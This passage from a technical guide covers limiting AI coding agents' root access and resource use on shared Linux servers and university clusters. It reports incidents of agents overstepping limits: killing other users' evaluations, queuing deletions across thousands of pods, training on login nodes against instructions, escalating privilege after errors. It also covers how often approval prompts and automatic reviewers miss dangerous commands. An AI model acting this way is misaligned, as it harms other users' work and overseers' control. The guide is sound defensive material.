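Nobody has to ask Ben before adding the rule, and he may never hear of it. Before, his files depended on his own settings and on the laboratory's administrators. Now they also depend on how `ana-ai` interprets an ambiguous request, and on every README and web page it reads. That makes sudo for one agent a decision for everybody who uses the machine. (Root matters much less inside a virtual machine with a single tenant, where nobody else's files are within reach.)

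The same thing can happen without any new rule. If Ana has full sudo without a password and runs an agent under her own account, the agent has it too. Linux has a "no new privileges" flag that prevents a process, and any process it starts, from gaining authority through programs such as sudo. Ana can set it by putting `setpriv --no-new-privs` before the command that starts the agent. The flag helps, but other services can still start programs for her account without it.

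### Why narrow rules can be wide

Allowing an agent to run everything except a few dangerous commands is not a workable compromise. Arch Linux describes such exceptions as "advisory at best", because anyone allowed to run everything else can easily get the same result another way.

Listing only the permitted commands is better than allowing every command, but a permitted command may do more than its name suggests. Anything started by a program running as root also runs as root, and many text editors can start other programs. For editing, sudo has a safer mode called `sudoedit`, which makes a temporary copy of the file, runs the editor under the caller's own account, and copies the result back.

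An asterisk wildcard in a sudo rule's arguments also matches spaces, so a rule meant to allow reading one set of log files may let the caller add the name of an unrelated file.

Debian also warns against giving anyone sudo rights to a program that they can modify. The restart rule above could indirectly do this. If `assay-web` runs as root and the agent can modify its code in `/srv/assay`, then restarting the service runs the agent's code as root. The service should run under its own account.

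The package manager is probably the most tempting case, because installing software is what agents most often need root for. On Debian, a rule for it might look like this:

```
ana-ai labserver = (root) NOPASSWD: /usr/bin/apt-get
```

A sudo rule that lets an agent run only the package manager as root is nearly as powerful as full sudo, because a package can contain scripts as well as files. Debian's *Package maintainer scripts and installation procedure* describes four such scripts, which the package system runs before and after it installs or removes the package. Since the agent started the package manager as root, these scripts also run as root, so whoever chooses the package chooses what root runs.

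Todd Miller, who maintains sudo, made the same point to a user who was worried about a different risk. In *sudo & apt-get*, Bradshaw (2015) agreed and added that even a package without scripts installs files as root. LWN's *Limiting the power of package installation in Debian* lists scheduled jobs, system services and new sudoers rules among the files a package can install. In a message that Mike (2018) replied to on a Debian mailing list, Lars Wirzenius complained that the Skype and Google Chrome packages add their makers to the sources the machine accepts software from.

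A contributor to a Debian mailing list (Debian, 2021) thought it was obvious that sudo rights for the package manager were insecure, and wondered whether users could be limited to installing packages signed with a key the system already trusts. That limit would keep out packages from strangers, but an agent could still remove a package that Ben needs.

The `apt-get` rule offers some protection against accidents. For example, a badly set `HOME` variable won't make the package manager delete Ben's home directory. The rule offers very little protection against an agent that looks for a way past an obstacle or follows instructions in a stranger's README.

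A script that belongs to root can do the same job with much less risk. Suppose the project needs a library for HDF5, a file format for scientific data. An administrator saves this as `/usr/local/sbin/install-assay-deps`:

```
#!/bin/sh
export DEBIAN_FRONTEND=noninteractive
/usr/bin/apt-get install --yes libhdf5-dev < /dev/null
```

The sudoers rule then names only the script:

```
ana-ai labserver = (root) NOPASSWD: /usr/local/sbin/install-assay-deps ""
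```

The empty quotation marks prevent the agent from adding arguments. The setting in the script's second line and the `< /dev/null` in its third keep the installer from asking questions that the agent could answer. The library's own scripts still run as root, but the administrator chose the library. These limits work only if the agent can't write to the script or its directory, and if the script doesn't read its list of packages from a file in the project. The drawback is that an administrator has to edit the script each time the project needs another library.

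### Groups that amount to root

An agent can have root's authority without appearing in the sudoers file. Docker's background service runs as root and carries out requests from members of the `docker` group with that authority. Docker warns that the group "grants root-level privileges to the user". Its members need no password, and their requests don't show up in sudo's log. This is why Paul keeps his agent's account out of the group.

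A person who uses Docker only occasionally doesn't need permanent membership in the docker group. Docker documents a way to open a shell with the group's access after entering a password.

Several other groups deserve the same caution. Members of `sudo` on Debian, or `wheel` on some other systems, usually have full sudo through a rule for the group. The `disk` group gives access to the storage devices themselves, where file permissions don't apply. The `lxd` group controls another container service that runs as root. An agent can easily end up in one of these if somebody sets up its account by copying Ana's list of groups. Two commands will show an administrator what the account has:

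```
id ana-ai
sudo -l -U ana-ai
```

The first lists its groups and the second its sudo rules.

### The case for giving an agent sudo

Scientific software often fails to build because a system library is missing. An agent with sudo can install the library and carry on. Without sudo, the agent may stop overnight, and its user won't find out until morning. Or it may use a slower workaround, such as compiling the library from source in its own home directory, which leaves the machine with two versions.

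An agent that administers a server has to restart services, change their settings and read protected logs, but it may not need root for everything. On Debian, members of the group `adm` can read many system logs, and a sudoers rule can let an account run particular commands with that group's permissions without becoming root.

These arguments are fairly strong on a single-user workstation, especially if the agent already runs under that person's account and can reach the files that matter most. On a shared server, everyone shares the risk of an arrangement that benefits Ana.

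Under Microsoft's principles for agents on Windows, an agent must not have permissions beyond those of the user who started it, "including administrative rights", and its permissions should be specific and limited in time. If Ana doesn't have sudo, her agent can't have it either. If she does, this limit alone would allow her agent full root, and only the same principle's call for least privilege would be a reason to withhold it.

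The limit is also hard to apply when more than one person gives the agent instructions. If `ana-ai` has sudo and takes requests from Ben, who doesn't have sudo, Ben can get commands run as root. The study *Agents of Chaos*, covered in a later section, included agents that had sudo and could take instructions from several people.

### Whether agents use more privilege than they need

Giving an agent sudo is easier to justify if it uses sudo only when nothing less will do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests this restraint with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios has a task and six tools, three with low privileges and three with high privileges, and any of the six can complete the task. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that the low-privilege tools were sufficient.

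*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a scenario in which an agent is asked to change an employee's manager in a company's records. The agent can use a low-privilege tool, which makes the change through the normal personnel system with its checks and notifications, or a high-privilege tool, which skips them by writing directly to the database.

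The agent has five turns. Its low-privilege tools may return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a high-privilege tool before trying all three low-privilege tools.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for Qwen3-8B, a small model that people can run on their own machines. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In the category that included root or administrator access, the rates were 83.5% for Qwen3-8B, 14.4% for GPT-5.2 and 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

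Failed commands made escalation more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool straight away in only five scenarios. It chose one after trying one low-privilege tool in 13 more scenarios, and after trying two in another 35.

Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. One such method raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on a separate test of harmful tasks from 21.6% to 85.8%, but the model's rate of excess privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, because the requests in ToolPrivBench are harmless and the problem is how the agent carries them out.

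In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues tried a simpler approach on eight models, labelling each tool's description with a privilege class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. In their version, each low-privilege tool failed on the first call and worked on the second. The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points (from 38.4% to 19.1%, for Qwen3.5-397B). Labels in the same format that gave response times instead of privilege didn't reduce over-privileged choices on any model.

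The benchmark's score, however, does not count cases where an agent tries each low-privilege tool once and then turns to a high-privilege one, even though a second attempt with a low-privilege tool would have worked. Parkinson and colleagues therefore also counted any use of a high-privilege tool. The table gives the percentage of scenarios for the five larger models. For the last column, the agent was instructed to use the minimum permissions and to retry at the same level after a failure.

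| Model | Too early, no labels | Too early, labels | At any point, no labels | At any point, labels | At any point, labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 77.2 | 73.0 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 62.9 | 71.3 | 51.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 87.3 | 76.5 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 16.0 | 9.7 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 3.3 |

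For several models, labels alone mostly delayed the use of a high-privilege tool. Labels combined with the instruction prevented it more often. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without a high-privilege tool, up from 18.8%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks best in the table, but without labels or the instruction it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios. It usually tried each low-privilege tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That would suit Ben on a shared server, but it would leave Ana with a lot of unfinished work.

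Parkinson and colleagues also tested three smaller models in scenarios without failures. One of them, Qwen3-8B, used a high-privilege tool in 8.1% of these scenarios, whereas with failures it chose one too early in 56.6%. So an agent that behaves well in a short trial may behave quite differently when the network keeps dropping.

How often a model takes too much privilege depends heavily on the test. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 20 "skills" in each of three areas (email, online shopping and file operations) and asked them to choose the least powerful skill sufficient for the task. The models failed in 35.5% to 52.7% of cases, mostly by choosing a broader skill than necessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 40.3%, although it scored below 3% in both runs of ToolPrivBench. The broader skills in FORTIS are often easier to choose because they need fewer details from the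 agent, such as the name of a particular folder. Many broad commands on a real machine also need fewer details than narrower ones.

ToolPrivBench and its follow-up used simulated tools, not sudo itself, and the agent chose from a list of six. In a shell, an agent has to think of sudo on its own, so it might be less likely to use it. But the errors in the benchmark had nothing to do with privilege, whereas a "Permission denied" error makes sudo an obvious thing to try. The tested models are also older than the ones that deleted home directories in 2026. The results are a good reason not to rely on an agent's restraint, but they don't show how often Ana's own agent would use sudo unnecessarily.

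### Doing without permanent administrator rights

The simplest substitute is for the agent to write out the command and the reason for it, then have Ana or an administrator run it. This works poorly for overnight jobs but suits a project that needs root twice a week, as long as the person reads the command before running it, which people don't always do.

Most software doesn't need root. Package managers such as conda, and Python's pip in a virtual environment, install into a directory that belongs to the user. Their packages can also run scripts, but only under the agent's account. University clusters, where ordinary users never get root, have worked this way for years. Installing this way takes more disk space, because each agent may have its own copy of several gigabytes of libraries, and it doesn't work for graphics card drivers.

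Services can often run under the agent's account too. If an administrator sets up `assay-web` as a user service, the agent can restart it with `systemctl --user restart assay-web` without needing a sudo rule. An administrator may have to enable "lingering" for the account so that the service keeps running when nobody is logged in.

Docker's documentation describes a mode in which the service runs without root. Inside a container run this way, the agent can appear to be root and install whatever the project needs with `apt-get`, without changing Ben's libraries. On the host, it still has only the rights of an ordinary account.

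Where a task does need root, the rule can have an end date. According to Arch Linux, `NOTAFTER` sets the time when a rule expires and `TIMEOUT` limits how long each command may run:

```
ana-ai labserver = (root) NOTAFTER=20261205180000Z TIMEOUT=10m \
    NOPASSWD: /usr/local/sbin/install-assay-deps ""
```

This rule stops working at 18:00 UTC on 5 December, even if everybody has forgotten about it by then.

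Setting permissions for each task would restrict an agent further, but a person or a program has to work out what each task requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes a small language model trained to do this from the task's description. Noyan used 600 synthetic office tasks with 15 possible permissions and held back 100 tasks for testing. Compared with granting every permission, giving each department only those its work might require removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted exposure. Adding the model's choice for each task removed 84.4%.

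However, 21% of the tasks lost at least one permission they needed, and Noyan had decided beforehand that an acceptable system should stay below 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, withheld needed permissions in only 11% of tasks in one comparison, but it granted unnecessary ones more often. Either model can also grant too much if an attacker has influenced the task description. A person could list the necessary permissions from the descriptions of these tasks, but not from a request like "fix the failing tests".

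*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes starting an agent with few permissions and letting it borrow others for a limited time. Each borrowed permission draws on a slowly refilling budget for as long as the agent holds it. In the paper's example, permission to read has a weight of 1, to write 3 and to administer 9. Permissions use up the budget faster as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things. The rate is multiplied by 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the fraction of the combination that the agent would have if the request were granted. The multiplier is 1.5 for one of the three and 3 for two, and the system refuses the third.

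The agent can see these prices and give back permissions it no longer needs. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa haven't tested the scheme, and they leave open whether the prices would affect what models do. The scheme also depends on permissions ending when the agent's temporary access is over. The issuer can cancel a token for a code repository, but full root is harder to take back, because an agent that has had it for ten minutes could have edited the sudoers file to keep its access.

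## Approval prompts and automatic checks on commands

File permissions and sudo rules apply to every program an account runs, but the harness can add limits that apply only to the agent. When the model requests a command, the harness can run it, refuse it, or stop and ask a person. The kernel checks permissions only once the command runs. The harness's limits are most useful when the agent runs under Ana's own account, because only the harness can then distinguish the agent's commands from hers.

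### Allow, ask and deny rules

Claude Code reads its rules from settings files. Ana might write this one:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(pytest)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny":  ["Bash(sudo *)", "Read(~/.ssh/**)"]
  }
}
```

The agent can then run the tests without asking, needs her approval for each `git push`, and can't use sudo or read her SSH keys. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks for a matching deny rule first, then an ask rule, then an allow rule, and stops at the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. In sudo, the last matching rule wins. Claude Code applies these rules whatever the model has read or concluded. An instruction in CLAUDE.md, a file of guidance that the model reads at the start of a session, only influences what the model tries.

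An administrator can put rules in managed settings, which users can't override. Claude Code also supports hooks, which are scripts that run before an action and can block it.

A rule for a shell command matches the command's text, so it can miss other ways of starting the same program. Anthropic says that such a rule covers the form Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Ana's deny rule will stop an agent that tries sudo after an error, but the sudoers file should be what prevents `ana-ai` from becoming root. Similarly, her rule about SSH keys covers Claude's own file tools and common commands such as `cat`, but not every program the agent might start.

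A sandbox closes much of this gap. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls in Codex. The operating system enforces a sandbox, which typically limits the agent to the current workspace, and an approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. Claude Code also sandboxes shell commands and the programs they start. A sandbox still applies if the model follows a stranger's instructions, but the agent program has to set it up first.

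| Limit | What enforces it | If Ana starts a different agent program |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance file | Nothing; it only influences the model | The program may not load it |
| Rules, prompts and automatic checks | The agent program | They don't apply |
| Sandbox | The kernel, at the agent program's request | It applies only if the new program sets one up |
| File permissions and sudo rules | The kernel and sudo | They still apply |

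### What people do with prompts

When a command needs approval, Claude Code shows it with a short description. The person can allow it once, allow it and stop further prompts for similar commands, or refuse. The second choice saves a rule that applies to every later session in that repository, including its worktrees (extra working directories that share the repository's history).

Most approval prompts in production show one raw command line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which also warns that "always allow" choices silently widen what the agent can do. A command line may reveal very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports of file damage it examined, user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them,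 the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on files. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

People describe their own habits in much the same way. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a third had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved by default. One interviewee who reads each request called this "exhausting".

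Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about its commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that was not significant. This matters because reviewing the code may not reveal damage done by a command, such as a deleted directory.

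In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) reported that they less often approved destructive or privileged commands without close review. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

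### How often people catch a dangerous command

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In March, the company had put the figure at 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules allow a whole interpreter such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything.

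A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of requests. Finding out whether people are checking commands requires showing them one they should refuse.

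Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, a second model that reviews commands in place of the person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The check blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that the check allowed, which gives this breakdown:

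| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both to agree would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check stopped by itself.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because testers let most dangerous commands through even early on. A laboratory that only cut the number of prompts would probably still miss most of them.

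The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and may have assumed that a test environment was harmless. A doctoral student with three years of data on the disk would probably look harder, but the study can't show how much harder. The study also comes from the company that sells the automatic check.

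People did considerably better in an experiment with fewer, plainer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. A $25 charge is easier to judge than a shell command, so better prompts can't explain the whole gap between the two studies.

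In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and referred all seven unrequested ones to the person, who approved 46% of them. A third group wrote standing rules in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and later approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that those rules referred to them. An ask rule only postpones the decision, though the person who writes it may think of it as a firm limit.

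Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with ones that used the automatic check. It took sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from users who had agreed to let the company analyse their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. The agent did something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check.

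Every session in the sample had already looked suspicious, so these rates don't describe ordinary work. The comparison between the rates is also uncertain, because users chose their own mode and some may switch to manual approval when a job is risky.

### Automatic review of each command

Anthropic calls its automatic check *auto mode*. The reviewing model compares the proposed action with what the user asked for and with a list of actions to block, such as sending secrets elsewhere or destroying files that existed before the session. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code normally goes back to asking the user for approval.

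Most reads, and edits inside the project directory, skip the review. Anthropic reasons that people can check such edits through version control. That works for code, but many research projects also keep data files that nobody has put in git. If Ben has one in `/srv/assay`, he can't count on version control to restore it after a bad edit.

In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 overeager actions that its employees had encountered in real sessions. Auto mode missed about nine of them (17%), though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but treated something the user said earlier as permission. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history on the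 server. Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had switched prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action, which the August experiment suggests few people do.

Auto mode has changed a lot since March, when the reviewing model was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5. Claude Code also runs `git status` before a command that could discard uncommitted work and shows the reviewer what would be lost. To clear a block, a user now has to name the specific thing at risk, such as the branch whose history the agent will overwrite. This requirement addresses the most common kind of miss in March.

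Anthropic's current list of blocked actions includes changes on a shared cluster that affect more than the resource the user named. It also covers deleting files from `/tmp` by age or wildcard, and recursive deletion when the reviewer can't tell which directory a variable refers to. The last two resemble what went wrong on Guillemot's machine in August, when a cleanup of old files in `/tmp` reached his home directory.

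Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks and passed some of the successful ones to Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%. The August announcement gives no new result for the 52 real actions, so it's unclear how far the 17% has fallen.

For prompt injection, the choice of model may matter more than the check. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. With all checks bypassed, the average success rate was still only 0.09%.

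Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and recent versions of Claude Code start in it on every plan. Each review takes a little time, and on some plans it adds to the user's bill. Anthropic says that team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), although the most active developers may also be the most likely to adopt it.

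OpenAI uses automatic review differently, as a second step after the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by agents inside the company. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without any review. The other 720 needed access outside it, and the automatic reviewer approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way four times and stopped to ask a person three times. With manual approval, people would have had to answer 720 prompts.

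The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, about the same as Anthropic's check in the August experiment. OpenAI's order has an advantage on a shared machine because, if the sandbox lets the agent write only to the project directory, the kernel blocks changes to Ben's home directory even if the reviewer would have wrongly allowed them. This protection holds as long as the agent hasn't asked to leave the sandbox. Neither company presents automatic review as a guarantee.

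### Rules for a whole cluster

Ana would choose the settings described so far for herself, but the Center for Advanced Research Computing (CARC) at the University of Southern California sets them for everyone on two clusters, Discovery and Endeavour, which thousands of people use. CARC's *AI Coding Agents*, last updated in July 2026, describes what happens when someone starts Claude Code or Codex there.

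The model first reads a guidance file that explains what each of the cluster's file systems is for and which directories to leave alone. The agent program also loads settings files owned by root, so users can't loosen the rules in the supported programs. These files deny some actions outright, such as reading private SSH keys or writing to `/etc`, require an approval prompt for others, and turn off the mode that bypasses prompts. OpenAI gives an example of a similar file that keeps Codex inside its sandbox.

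A script called `precheck.sh` runs before each shell command or file action. It checks the command or path, then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user, and records the decision in an audit log. CARC uses the script for rules that depend on the situation, such as keeping heavy computations off the login nodes, the machines where everybody logs in.

Another rule protects shared data. Suppose Ben's group has left its directory under `/project2` writable by everyone on the cluster. Ana's agent needs disk space, so it tries to delete large old files there. The kernel would allow this, but the script blocks it because the directory belongs to another group. Correcting the permissions would protect Ben's group better, since it would also stop Ana and her old scripts. But administrators of a cluster with thousands of users can't easily tell which directories were left open by mistake, and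 the script can protect all the open directories in the meantime.

CARC tested the script with hundreds of made-up requests, without running any of the commands, and it gave the expected answer each time. During a maintenance window, the team then put the agents through more than 60 real scenarios on the cluster and adjusted the rules. This is more testing than most laboratories will do. It shows that the script handles the situations the team thought of, but CARC gives no figures for how often the script misses a harmful command in daily use.

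CARC also acknowledges that a user can still install another copy of the agent program, and that a firm boundary across the cluster would need network and credential controls. Purdue University's computing centre had the same problem with settings it published for five agent programs and described as enforced on its clusters. It withdrew them after testing because a system-wide file doesn't reliably control a program that each user installs and configures, according to Purdue RCAC's *Harness Settings (Retired)*. Purdue now supplies only files that describe its clusters to agents, and users set their own permissions.

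USC's approach still seems worthwhile for preventing accidents. Most people have little reason to install another copy if the supplied one works, and the rules then apply without anyone needing to remember them. But a researcher who installs the version of Codex they're used to may lose some of this protection without noticing. Ben can't tell which version Ana is using, so he should still restrict access to his directory.

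### Sudo behind a prompt

Ana could remove her deny rule for sudo and have Claude Code ask her each time, or rely on sudo's own password check. Either way, she has to approve each command, which helps only if she reads it. The password check confirms that she is at the keyboard, but she can type her password without reading the command. If she refused dangerous commands as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, about 86 of every 100 would run as root, or 95 late in a long session. Without a sudoers rule, sudo would refuse all of them.

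People say they treat root differently. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56.1% said they would never grant an agent root or sudo access, and 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully. But the survey by Wu and colleagues covered seven types of action, including destructive and privileged commands, and for each type, between 21% and 36% of developers often approved requests without close review.

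On a shared server, Ana's agent can also damage Ben's work, but only Ana sees the approval prompt. Automatic review checks commands more carefully, but mainly for whether Ana authorised them, and she may authorise something Ben would object to. An 11% miss rate is also harder to accept when the missed commands run as root.

If the agent writes out its root commands for an administrator to run, it could collect them in one short script instead of asking about each. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may look harder at a whole proposal, although some of the plan rejections are probably about how to write the code and not about safety. For packages, `apt-get --simulate install libhdf5-dev` lists what the real command would install and remove, without needing root. If a library that Ben uses is on the list, the administrator can ask him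 first.

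## Jobs, login nodes and storage that everyone shares

Suppose Ana's agent has its own account, no sudo rights and no access to Ben's files. It can still stop Ben from working, because the two accounts share processors, a file server and a network address. File permissions and sudo rules control what an account may access or run, but not how much of a shared service it may use. Approval prompts don't help much either, because the commands that cause trouble, such as a file search or a login, look harmless.

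### How a cluster works

A cluster is a group of computers that people use through a single point of entry. Ana logs in over SSH to a login node, where she edits files and prepares work but doesn't run her analysis. She writes a job script that requests, say, four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and two hours, and submits it to the scheduler. On many university clusters the scheduler is Slurm, which queues jobs, starts them on compute nodes and enforces usage limits, according to Virginia Tech ARC's *Slurm Overview*. The login and compute nodes share network storage, so Ana can use her files on any of them.

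This works well when people submit a few jobs and come back later, but agents work faster. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, recorded activity on Harvard's FASRC cluster from 7 July to 1 August 2026. People who used agents were 19.5% of those observed but accounted for 55.8% of job submissions and 42.7% of the time used on graphics processors (GPUs). The median agent issued 3.53 commands a minute, compared with 0.17 for a person. Agents cancelled 10.3% of their jobs, compared with 2.3% for people. Some of the difference may arise because researchers with a lot of computing to do have more reason to try an agent.

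Agents also check whether a job has finished more often than people do, sending the scheduler 3.18 queries per job against 1.87. Some do it in a loop with no pause. Slurm answers everyone's queries, so a few such loops can delay other people's submissions. A draft of LUMI's *AI agent guide*, for a European supercomputer in Finland, reports that rapid polling has made Slurm completely unresponsive, and rules out polling at intervals of seconds. Aalto University's *AI Agents on HPC* asks for at least 15 seconds between queries, and Clemson University forbids rapid loops of Slurm commands. Administrators can also set recent versions of Slurm to limit how quickly each user sends requests.

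Aalto gives users a text containing its 15-second rule to paste into their agent's instructions, but instructions alone may not be enough. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a research agent once trained a model on a login machine even though its instructions forbade this. The researchers then added a wrapper script that rejected training commands outside a Slurm job. The same agent ended its turn after submitting each job, which saved the cost of running the language model while the job waited and is also a simple way to avoid polling.

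### Repeated SSH failures at MIT

MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, requires people to connect through an intermediate server, called a jump host, and to confirm the login with a second factor, usually on a phone. An agent can't complete this login and, according to CSAIL's *Agentic Coding Best Practices*, will usually treat the failure as temporary and try again.

After repeated failed login attempts, the program sshguard blocks the address they come from. The first block lasts two minutes and each later block lasts twice as long as the one before, so block number *n* lasts 2^*n* minutes. The tenth block lasts 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours, and the first ten together last 2,046 minutes, or about 34 hours.

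If an agent gets its first block at 6 p.m. on a Friday and keeps trying, the tenth ends at about 4 a.m. on Sunday. The eleventh would last until Monday afternoon, hours into the workday.

Sshguard blocks by IP address, so if the agent runs on a shared workstation, everyone on that workstation loses access to CSAIL's machines, even if the agent has its own account. A whole office loses access if its computers reach the internet through one public address. Asking the administrators to lift the block doesn't help until somebody stops the agent, because its next failures will trigger a longer block.

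CSAIL's solution is for the person to open the connection before starting the agent. SSH can keep an authenticated connection open and send later ones through it, so the agent never meets the second check. In CSAIL's recommended settings, the connection closes after 30 minutes without use. The agent can test it first:

```
ssh -O check jump.csail.mit.edu && ssh groenig-5 squeue --me
```

The second command, which lists the user's jobs from a compute node, runs only if the first finds an open connection. If the first finds none, CSAIL wants the agent to stop and tell the user rather than try another machine or fall back to a password. The same applies when login credentials expire during a long task, since this looks to the agent like any other failed login.

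This arrangement weakens the second factor somewhat. While the connection is open, any program running under Ana's account can use it without her confirmation. An agent running under `ana-ai` can't use Ana's connection, so she would have to open another from that account.

### File searches on network storage

An agent that starts work on an unfamiliar project often searches the whole directory tree. This is quick on a laptop, but on network storage the computer must request the contents of each directory from the file server, and then usually each file's *metadata*, such as its size and permissions. A search of a large tree can require millions of metadata requests, even if it reads little data.

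Per user, agents on the Harvard cluster walked directory trees about 7.9 times as often as people did and ran 6.7 times as many recursive text searches. *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NSF NCAR), warns that such searches cause a metadata "storm" that slows the file system for everyone. Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) in Ohio gives a similar warning about programs that open and close files in tight loops. At CSAIL, agents that index a large directory tree from a public login server can also make that server unresponsive.

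The remedy is a narrower search. The first command below goes through every project on the server, and the second looks only in Ana's project and at most three levels down:

```
find /srv -name "*.csv"
find /srv/assay -maxdepth 3 -name "*.csv"
```

NCAR tells agents never to search at or above the shared top-level directories. CSAIL recommends starting the agent inside the project and putting its temporary build files on the machine's own disk. Giving each agent a separate machine would reduce the load on the login node, but not on a file server that all the machines still use.

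A storage quota doesn't prevent metadata storms, because it limits how much a user stores, not how often the user's programs request file metadata. Zheng and colleagues explain why a limit on requests is hard to set. One person may run several agents, each of which starts a new process for every command, so a per-process limit achieves little. A per-account limit low enough to stop a storm may also slow down a legitimate analysis that runs on many machines. A slowed agent may retry and add to the load.

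### Jobs that belong to someone else

Agents can also damage a particular person's work by acting on the wrong job. The agent in Anthropic's log might have done this when it guessed which job "cancel my job" meant. On a Slurm cluster where everyone has an account, Slurm records who submitted each job, and an ordinary user who tries to cancel someone else's gets an error. This would have stopped the agent from cancelling another person's job, but not from cancelling the wrong one of the user's own jobs.

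Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a larger case. A researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model took down all similar evaluations, including every other user's, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic attributes this and similar incidents to reckless attempts to complete the user's task, and found no sign of a hidden goal. It reports that the final version is much improved.

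In August 2026, Anthropic described another case. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of containers on a cluster) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, flagged and stopped the commands before they ran.

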